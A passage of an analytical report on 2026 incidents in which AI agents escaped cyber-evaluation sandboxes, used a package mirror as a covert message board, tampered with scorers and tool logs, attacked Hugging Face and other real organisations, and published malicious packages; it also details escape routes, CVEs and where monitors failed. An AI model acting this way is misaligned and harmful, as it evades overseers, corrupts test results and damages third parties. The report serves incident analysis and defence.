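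The stolen secrets included Artifactory's master keys and the credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring, but monitoring is a weaker safeguard if the monitored system can access its credentials.

That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity by Artifactory's cloud identities. Every timed step in the table came afterwards. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert and three minutes after an agent solved its assigned challenge with a working exploit of the intended kind. On July 20, they removed six pods and 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also wiped the nodes they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. A rebuild is the cautious choice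 because, once an attacker has had administrator rights over a cluster, the cluster's own records are poor evidence that nothing harmful remains.

This account comes mainly from OpenAI, which says the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisers helped validate its key findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

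### Cluster software that trusts its own network

On July 19 the agents mostly used credentials. Flaws in cluster software can give a similar result to a program that has none.

In March 2025, the Kubernetes project disclosed CVE-2025-1974 in ingress-nginx, a widely used add-on that directs incoming web traffic to the right pods. One part of the add-on checks new routing rules before the cluster accepts them. Its developers assumed that only the API server would send it rules, but any program on the cluster's internal pod network could send them without logging in and use them to run code inside the add-on. In a default installation, the add-on can read every secret in the cluster. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the maintainers fixed it in versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1. In November 2025, they announced that they would stop maintaining ingress-nginx in March 2026, so clusters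 that still use it will not get fixes for flaws found after that date.

That attack requires access to the pod network, which a sandbox running as a pod has from the start unless network rules prevent it. OpenAI's report confirms that its research environment used Kubernetes, and AISI supports Kubernetes for running Inspect's sandboxes. This does not imply that either organization uses ingress-nginx, which OpenAI's report does not mention.

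Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, has a job service that runs whatever code it receives. In the versions that CVE-2023-48022 covers, the service did not authenticate the sender. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because its documentation tells users to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. Attackers nevertheless found many Ray clusters open to the internet and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Ray 2.52.0, released in late 2025, added token authentication, but operators have to turn it on.

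Anyscale's position is reasonable for a company whose network contains only its own staff and their programs, but not if a model under test can send traffic to that network. OpenAI said in 2022 that it used Ray to train its largest models. That statement was about training, and OpenAI's incident report does not mention Ray, so there is no public evidence that a sandboxed model at OpenAI could have reached a Ray cluster. A lab that uses Ray near its sandboxes should turn on authentication even if its network looks closed.

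### Notebook servers

Researchers often analyse test results in notebooks, documents that combine code with its output. The best known notebook software is Jupyter. The user types code into a browser page, which sends it to a web server. The server passes the code to a separate process called a kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel), which keeps running and holds variables in memory between steps. The kernel runs the code with the permissions of the user who started it and returns text, tables or images, which Jupyter displays and saves in the notebook file.

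A notebook server is designed to run arbitrary code, and its main protection is a token that the browser must present. Jupyter normally creates the token when it starts and prints it in a link, so copies may end up in logs or screenshots. Anyone who has the token and can reach the server can run code as the user running the server. Most servers also offer a terminal with direct shell access. On a researcher's machine, that shell may have credentials for the cluster, the model's host and the stored results of other tests.

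A notebook file keeps its saved outputs until someone clears them. If a program once printed a password, a copy of the notebook placed in a sandbox as task material would expose that password to the model. Outputs can also contain web code. Jupyter is designed to block active content in notebooks that the user has not run or marked as trusted, and a researcher who opens a notebook written by a model relies on this check.

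Orchestration tools, notebooks and evaluation harnesses have all had security flaws. In April 2026, the maintainers of marimo, a newer Python notebook, disclosed CVE-2026-39987. The server checked logins on its other connections but not on the terminal, so anyone who could reach the server could open a shell without a token. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and version 0.23.0 fixed it. The security company Sysdig recorded an attack within ten hours of the disclosure. By default, marimo accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the flaw endangers only servers that someone has opened to a wider network, as teams often do to share a server.

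CVE-2025-53000 was a flaw in nbconvert, Jupyter's tool for converting notebooks to other formats. To convert certain saved images to PDF, nbconvert called an outside drawing program, but on Windows it could instead run a file with the right name from the current folder. Versions up to 7.16.6 had the flaw, and 7.17.0 fixed it. Evaluation servers mostly run Linux, so a researcher's Windows laptop would be a more likely target. An older JupyterLab flaw, CVE-2024-43805, did not depend on the operating system. Opening a malicious notebook or previewing a malicious Markdown file could let the file's author read the user's data and send requests in the user's name. JupyterLab 4.2.5 and 3.6.8 fixed it.

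OpenAI's account of the July events does not mention notebook servers. A lab can reduce the risk by keeping these servers off any network that sandboxes can reach and by opening model-produced files on a machine without valuable credentials.

### The harness and grader as targets

A lab can do without notebooks, but its harness and grader must read what the model produces, and some file formats make this unsafe. A file in Python's pickle format can run code in the program that loads it, and Python's documentation says to load only trusted files. An archive can contain paths that place files outside the intended folder if the program unpacking it doesn't check them. If the grader is a language model, even ordinary text may be unsafe, since it can include instructions addressed to the grader.

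A grader can also give wrong results if it runs in the container where the model worked. Coding evaluations often end by running a test suite on the model's program, and the model may already have changed the tools that the suite uses. A fresh container avoids that problem, but the model's code still runs alongside the tests and may interfere with them.

In most of Pillar Security's seven findings, the coding agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote a file in the project folder, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran commands from that file. Miner lists several such programs in Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent. The editor's hook system, which runs set commands at certain moments, accepted a settings file that the agent had written (CVE-2026-48124, fixed in version 3.0.0). The Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had modified. These are consumer tools, and Pillar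 did not test evaluation harnesses. But a harness that copies a model's working folder to the host and then runs Git, Python or a build tool there would have the same weakness.

OpenAI's models have attacked the infrastructure used to test them. In one case during training, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent exploited a weakness in this setup to write files into the environment that held the hidden copy, gained access to the library and copied it into its submission. The grader gave the submission full credit, which made the score invalid and, because this was training, also made similar behaviour more likely in future.

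METR found that in later evaluations, some agents that were meant to be isolated worked together on several large projects to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit vulnerabilities. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

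Many agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they looked for ways to alter or delete the records of their actions. METR reports that they built working prototypes for faking records of their tool use. OpenAI describes attempts to tamper with outputs and message logs, put malicious code into the evaluator's container and print text meant to mislead the grader. It says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors saw, and it found little evidence that the models tried to deceive human reviewers.

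This is good evidence that keeping the logs out of the model's reach works against the methods the models tried, but weaker evidence about methods nobody noticed. OpenAI found the attempts partly by reading the models' written reasoning, where they described their plans very openly. A model that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

The separation also depends on the control layer. The agents that took over a challenge container's endpoints on July 19 controlled part of a running test. A model with that much access may no longer need to trick the grader through its output, since it could perhaps change the test conditions instead. Logs stay trustworthy after such a break-in only if they go to a system that cannot be altered with the cluster's credentials.

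## Package mirrors and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Agents had been using the package server to get out of the sandbox for weeks before they took it over on July 19. They first reached the internet through it in May, and in July they used it to attack Hugging Face.

### Why a closed sandbox still needs packages

Most programs depend on libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries depend on others. An agent often discovers which packages it needs only when a build fails. A lab can put the likely packages into the image in advance, but a task that needs a different one will then fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July incident, lets agents install packages during a task. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), its published setup blocks all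 outside connections except those for routine package installation and for the tools needed to build V8, a JavaScript engine.

When a sandbox requests a package from a caching mirror, the mirror returns a stored copy if it has one. Otherwise it downloads the package from the public registry, stores it and returns a copy. Tests that use stored packages therefore keep working when the registry is down.

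A package mirror is a weak point because the sandbox chooses what the mirror fetches. A firewall that keeps sandboxes off the internet has to let the mirror through, so the restriction depends on the mirror accepting only requests for real packages from approved registries. If that check has a flaw, a sandbox may be able to make the mirror contact other addresses and return the replies, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Artifactory supports many package formats, each with its own rules about names and addresses, so such a flaw could occur in many places. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has disclosed separate SSRF flaws in how it handles Ansible, Terraform and Cargo packages.

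Other helper services can leak in the same way. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT's code sandbox. The sandbox blocked web traffic but allowed DNS queries, which look up website addresses, and Check Point showed that these queries could carry data in both directions. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence of real-world abuse.

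### From a shared credential to administrator rights

OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential. The credential was meant to let agents fetch packages, but it also let them leave files on the server. Each run had its own container, but all the runs shared one storage space. METR points out that Artifactory also does not separate its users' activity, so agents in different sandboxes could see what others had fetched.

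The first known file that an agent wrote there dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that referred to several Google Drive links it could not open. It tried to reach them by SSRF through Artifactory, which failed but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. By May 13, more agents were finding such notes and writing their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents needed no vulnerability to create it, because the shared credential allowed everything they did.

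On May 26, agents found a working SSRF flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Other agents reached the internet the same day through OpenAI's web cache. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach.

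Agents first gained administrator rights on June 26, during an ExploitGym run. They needed only the shared credential, because an old part of Artifactory that renews login tokens did not properly check the tokens' signatures. The agents created lasting accounts for themselves, and from June 29 they could also run their own code on the server by installing it as add-ons. This continued until late on July 4, when the volume of agent activity took the server offline.

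### The rebuild and the second way out

Responders investigated on July 5, found the unauthorized account and add-ons, and took the server down. A rebuilt server came online early on July 6. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. It reported the token flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

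These were sensible repairs for the flaw the responders had found. But the rebuilt server still ran Artifactory and still fetched outside content at the request of the models under test. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after it came online, agents reached a public bug tracker on the internet.

That afternoon the agents made a new message board by putting messages in the names of folders in Artifactory's cache. METR found that they could do this with only the permissions needed to install packages. The rebuild had removed the shared credential, but the sandboxes still shared a cache, and a cache that many sandboxes both fill and read can pass information between them.

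The delay since May had probably made the problem worse. The model that did most of this was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it had been in training while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and it thinks this probably made the model more likely to think of a board on Artifactory during the evaluation.

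On July 9, an agent gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox, and later that night a second agent independently did the same. When the second agent tried to contact the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so those controls evidently did not depend on the machine it had taken over. The agent still got out through flaws in Artifactory, the package mirror. The container, the virtual machine and the network rules were each a layer of defence, but the network rules allowed access to the mirror.

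### Hugging Face, July 11 to 13

Once they had internet access, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there, confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to the accounts' content, and posted them to the board.

Hugging Face's servers open and process the datasets that users upload. On July 11, a malicious dataset made one of these servers reveal its settings, including credentials for the production systems. Agents then used a different flaw in the same service to run commands on it. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and gained root on at least one production machine. From there they collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories, the company's private network and its messaging system. They obtained administrator-level access to one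 Kubernetes cluster and created a privileged pod in another. They got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, including a 731 MB file from CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. On July 13, they altered a private source repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code), which nobody merged. A merged change could have reached other companies, since many AI developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean". The company was still assessing customer data at the time.

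Hugging Face's dataset workers and OpenAI's package server had much the same weakness. Both processed files from untrusted people or programs, on machines from which a successful attacker could reach credentials for other systems.

Two other outside services played a smaller part. The agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to anyone, and used it as a base. They also used a leaked login to store files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of that account.

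### How many agents took part, and why

METR's August investigation, conducted with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, covers July 7 to 13 in most detail. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

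Most agents never found the board, and somewhat more than half of those that used it joined the attack. Among the 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began, the share was above 90%. Many of these agents had found the board while looking for ways around their task, so an agent that was simply shown it might not have joined. METR found that the agents that joined recognised the attack as outside their assignment and took part largely because it seemed useful to the other agents.

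The agents may not have needed to attack anyone. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. Only a mistaken belief about the scorer's checks stopped them from submitting the flags, which METR understands they could have done.

The counts are more reliable than the account of motives. They come from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. METR believes the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board from July 7 to 13. The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days on site, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. METR could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had presented some of the evidence misleadingly.

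Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not do. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible, but the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. The agents of May 8 and May 12 had also been stuck, because they lacked a file, and so had o1-preview in 2024, because its target would not start.

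OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board the longer they could work, and it had given some of them far more reasoning time than its products offer. Removing broken tasks should therefore lower the pressure to escape without weakening the test much. It wouldn't remove that pressure altogether, because an agent that hasn't solved a task can't easily tell whether it is hard or impossible.

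### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the problem on three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no action | Agents kept using both through June |
| June 27 | An alert about a scan of the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents were running code on the server by June 29 |
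| July 5 | An administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7 | Agents were on the internet again on July 8 |

The June 27 decision looks the worst in hindsight. The responders understood what the agents were doing and could have stopped the run that day, before the first confirmed use of the malicious add-ons. However, a cyber evaluation routinely produces scans and attempted break-ins, so an alert about one is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The target should still have stood out, since Artifactory was not part of any task.

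On July 5, the evidence was much stronger, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. The on-call staff had described the board eight days earlier. The company treated the compromise as a flaw in one server and repaired it without asking what the agents would try next. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

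Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off the agents' access on July 13. It disclosed the attack publicly on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the two events only on July 20, while investigating the July 19 takeover. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and sent them to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own break-in.

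### Hugging Face's evidence and JFrog's advisories

SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's first statement as marketing until somebody corroborated it, since the story advertised how capable the models were. Hugging Face's disclosure is good corroboration because the company wrote it before knowing who the attacker was. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The two accounts differ on one detail. Hugging Face initially described two flaws that let the intruder run code, while OpenAI's later report says the first successful step revealed files without running any commands.

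Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the logs because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. An evaluation lab could face the same problem after an escape, so it should have a model ready that can analyse such logs without rejecting them.

JFrog published its first advisories about the Artifactory flaws on July 27. OpenAI's report gives a CVE number for only one of them, CVE-2026-66384. The descriptions of the others below match the incident.

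| CVE | What failed | JFrog's rating | Likely part in the incident | First fixed version in the newest affected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 | A signature check on login tokens, which let ordinary users become administrators | High | Administrator compromise of June 26 | 7.146.27 |
| CVE-2026-65618 | Checks on the addresses that the server contacts | Medium | Possible route to the internet | 7.133.6 |
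| CVE-2026-65923, CVE-2026-65924, CVE-2026-65925 | The same kind of check for Ansible, Terraform and Cargo packages | Medium | Possible routes to the internet | 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-65617 | Unsafe processing of package data | High | Code execution and theft of the signing key on July 13 | 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-66384 | Limits on where the server stores cached Docker images | Medium | Substitution of a benchmark image from July 9 | 7.161.16 |

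The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL (2026), scores the two high-rated flaws at 8.8 out of 10 and the SSRF flaws for which it gives a figure at 6.5 to 6.8. This ranking makes sense for most companies, but in an evaluation lab, a flaw that lets a sandbox choose where the mirror connects is an escape route. A lab that promptly patched only high and critical flaws would have left that route open.

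JFrog published 13 Artifactory flaws on July 27. NCSC-NL's advisory attributes all of them to OpenAI's models, which is probably too broad, since Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for version 7.161.15 credit eight to OpenAI. One of the 13, CVE-2026-65618, may not have been new. Its fix came in version 7.133.6, while other flaws published the same day needed 7.133.27, so JFrog had probably fixed it some time before. If the agents used that flaw, OpenAI's server was out of date.

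JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the episode as a success for quick repair. It says OpenAI was running a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event", but does not identify that event. The event can't be the June 26 compromise, because OpenAI did not report the flaw to JFrog until July 6. It may be something that happened on July 5 or July 19. Even then, "fully patched" can only mean patched against the flaws known at the time, since agents got out again on July 8 and JFrog did not publish CVE-2026-66384 until August 12. OpenAI cut its research sandboxes off from Artifactory on July 20, 55 days after the first successful SSRF on May 26.

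JFrog lists 43 Artifactory flaws published between July 27 and August 28, 2026, compared with nine from the start of 2024 until then, which suggests the software had received little scrutiny. Most of the 43 probably played no part in the incident. The last, CVE-2026-82329, could give administrator rights, without a login, to anyone who could reach a server with default settings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of reports that attackers were using it, and the US government added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2. A sandbox that can install packages can normally reach the mirror, which is the main condition for that attack.

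### Would production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It bases this argument on experiments it ran afterwards, because the evaluation ran without those safeguards.

OpenAI's classifiers would very likely have flagged the ExploitGym work as high risk, but that flag would not have distinguished the escape from permitted work. ExploitGym tasks require working exploits, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that followed the rules, and turning them on would have stopped the test as well as the attack. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this.

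OpenAI's auto-review system is more relevant because a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions before they run. In principle, it could reject an attack on the package server while allowing the assigned exploit. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recorded run that OpenAI tested. But the agents in those runs did not know of a reviewer. They worked hard to deceive a scorer that they thought would read their actions, and they might have tried to deceive a reviewer too.

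OpenAI measured a roughly hundredfold reduction with its production coding software. Applied crudely to the 700 agents in the attack, that reduction would leave about seven. Seven agents would have had far less help from one another, and the attack might never have started. However, METR traces both the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers to a single agent.

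OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. However, the June 27 alert also reached people in time, and they let the run continue. An earlier page would have helped only if staff had been more ready to stop a test, and OpenAI has since tried to ensure that they are with new rules for responders.

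The safeguards might well have prevented this attack, but that doesn't excuse the weak containment, because a test that deliberately leaves them off needs a sandbox that works even when the model doesn't cooperate.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta alleges that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

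The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state would have to prove these allegations in court.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

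The technical report contains some of the state's best evidence on foreseeability. By OpenAI's own dates, its staff had seen agents get past the network restrictions more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and had confirmed an administrator-level compromise six days before it. OpenAI can answer that the July 8 route used a different flaw, which nobody knew about, and that no AI system had done anything like this before. That answer is stronger for the specific flaw than for the general danger, because the company knew by July 5 that its agents could break into the package server, and it let them use the server again two days later.

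## Outside evaluation suppliers and misconfigured test environments

OpenAI ran its July tests on its own infrastructure, but labs also send models to outside companies that design cyber tests and host the machines. One is Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the US. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

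### What a lab relies on a supplier for

A testing supplier decides which machines can reach the internet, what the fictional targets are called and how the test is isolated from other systems. The lab depends on these decisions much as it depends on the code in a library, but it has fewer ways to check them. It can identify a library's exact code by version number and digest, whereas a hosted environment can change between runs. There is also no equivalent of the CVE system to warn other customers about a wrong network setting.

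The work is also hurried. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that testing a model before release requires at least thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

Irregular normally checks that the name of a fictional target company does not match a real company or website. But people register new domains all the time, so a name that was safe when the supplier wrote the test may later lead to a real site.

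### Anthropic's incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations from Irregular's test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its partner. Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, and the prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

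One test involved a malicious employee trying to steal data from a fictional company, whose name turned out to match a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

In another test, which measured hacking skill, a document included instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude Mythos 5 carried out a real supply chain attack by publishing a malicious package under that name. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security checks removed it. In that time, 15 real systems at organisations unconnected to the test downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials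 from it to get further into that company's systems.

The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic started looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. The two victims it had reached by July 30 had not detected the attacks either.

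The first search missed some transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

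Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Monitoring tools also struggled to tell permitted hacking from real attacks, as they did at OpenAI. Both problems make the model's behaviour hard to monitor, but one simple test before the run starts can check whether a machine can reach the internet.

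### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on July 29. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model had also received a prompt saying it was offline and mistaken a real website for the fictional target with the same name. The model exploited a basic weakness and operated the site with credentials it found. Irregular paused the evaluations and told OpenAI that it had added safeguards.

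Meta disclosed its case on August 5, saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) repeats The Information's report, based on unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal systems.

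Meta's disclosure left much unexplained. In a letter of August 7, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta when and how it had detected the attack, whether anyone had monitored the tests in real time, what it had changed, and whether the assigned task could be solved as designed (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

Irregular says all these disclosures concern one issue in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Both accounts may be partly right if several scenarios shared one network fault and the matching company name affected only one of them. The difference matters to customers because a shared network fault would have exposed even tests whose targets had safe names. Irregular says it has fixed the problems and has no active issues.

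The order of events also shows how slowly a warning can reach a supplier's other customers. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and other labs could have unknowingly used the faulty environment during that time. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer too. A lab that finds a fault in a supplier's environment should therefore expect other labs to be exposed, and the contract should specify who will tell them.

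### AISI's open internet access

AISI had deliberately opened its internet connection so that agents could download tools, but it meant them to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but it did not specify what they could do on the internet.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, including the attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. One agent publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge and posted instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Public websites thus served the same purpose as the shared package cache at OpenAI.

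Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going out of scope. This probably encouraged the behaviour, although AISI found that agents sometimes went out of scope even with the correct instructions.

AISI detected the activity on July 28, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The activity was discovered much faster than the incidents at Irregular, but detection depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous way to send data. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring to block out-of-scope actions during a run, along with checks that each task can be solved as intended. Open internet access was standard in its cyber tests before the incident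 but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### New requirements for suppliers

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

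Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. The only outside connection goes to the model's own interface, with the access keys stored outside the sandbox.
- The evaluator first asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision.
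- The evaluator confirms that the task can be solved.
- The prompt states the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor that knows the scope of the test watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves that scope.

Verifying isolation before each evaluation would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. It is also the easiest of these measures for a lab to confirm for itself, because the lab can require a connection test result before providing the model.

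The monitoring requirement is harder to meet. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore be able to check the network traffic directly, without relying on the model's description of its environment.

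Anthropic has since resumed outside cyber evaluations under these practices. It still allows internet access when a test needs it, but first considers with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

### Real websites in Anthropic's own tests

The problem extended beyond cyber tests run by outside suppliers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described Claude acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

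Anthropic groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

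*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Some tests are less realistic without the live web, but the link-shortening cases show how a narrower limit can fail. A tool that checks only the address a model requests can miss a redirect to another site, so the limit also needs to apply to the final destination.

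### Misconfiguration or capability?

Irregular told Reuters that its case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly argues that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", because the models had been connected to the internet by mistake and told they had no access. Blunt Rochester calls misconfigurations with sandbox partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

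| Case | How the model reached the internet | What the open connection does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | It continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | It published malware despite clear signs that the registry was real |
| Research model at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | It attacked an unrelated company before it stopped |
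| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Little, on the published account |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Meta has published too little to judge |
| AISI's tests | Access allowed on purpose | An agent created fake identities to deceive a maintainer |
| Anthropic's October cases | Web access available for the work | Claude worked around limits on sites and in its own tool |
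| OpenAI's Hugging Face case | Previously unknown flaws in the package mirror | Agents had to break through a restriction to get online |

Irregular is right that the models did not have to break out of its environment. Blunt Rochester's letter obscures this by describing successful "efforts" to gain internet access in all the companies' cases. But a network setting that should block the internet is part of the sandbox's boundary, and Anthropic counts the configuration as a layer of defence. If that setting is wrong, the sandbox has failed at its main job, whether or not the model did anything sophisticated to get online.

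The misconfiguration is a weaker explanation of what the models did once they were online. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. In September, it said it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

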